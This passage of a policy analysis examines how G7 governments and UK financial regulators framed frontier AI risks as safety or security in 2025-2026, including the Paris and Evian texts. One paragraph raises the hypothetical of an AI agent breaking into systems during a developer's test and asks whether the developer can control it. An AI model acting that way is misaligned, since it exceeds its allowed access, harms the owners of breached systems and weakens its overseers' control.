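But an institute that finds a model helps with weapons usually cannot make another government share information or require a developer to delay a release. Leaders have the authority to commit their governments to such steps, but they said less about the risks as the work moved to the institutes.

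The evidence suggests that political attention to frontier safety fell in 2025 and that technical work declined less. Kraus was right about the texts available when he wrote in August 2025, but his account does not cover 2026.

### The return as security

The G7 ministers named severe misuse again in Paris, under the heading of secure AI and with American consent. The leaders did not repeat the list at Evian, but they discussed the risks with AI executives over lunch.

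Bitter argues that the substance of the Evian discussions more than made up for the smaller number of digital commitments. This is a reasonable view of the discussions themselves, which dealt with frontier models much more directly than the Kananaskis statement had, but it is too generous to the written results, in which the leaders mainly asked officials to talk and share information.

Security officials were already taking more practical steps. In May 2026 the Bank of England, Britain's financial regulator and the Treasury told financial institutions how to prepare for cyber risks from frontier models, advice that banks can follow whether their governments call the subject safety or security. The Bank warned that AI was uncovering many flaws and that firms and their suppliers would have to fix them quickly.

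The choice of word matters more when there is no attacker. Cybersecurity officials can repair a flaw no matter who exploited it, but if an AI agent broke in during a developer's test, someone also has to find out why and whether the developer can control the agent.

The French chair's statement is the only G7 text of 2026 that covers unintended behaviour of this kind. In the Paris declaration, which all the members approved, the ministers addressed accidental harm from AI models only with a brief reference to "design flaws".
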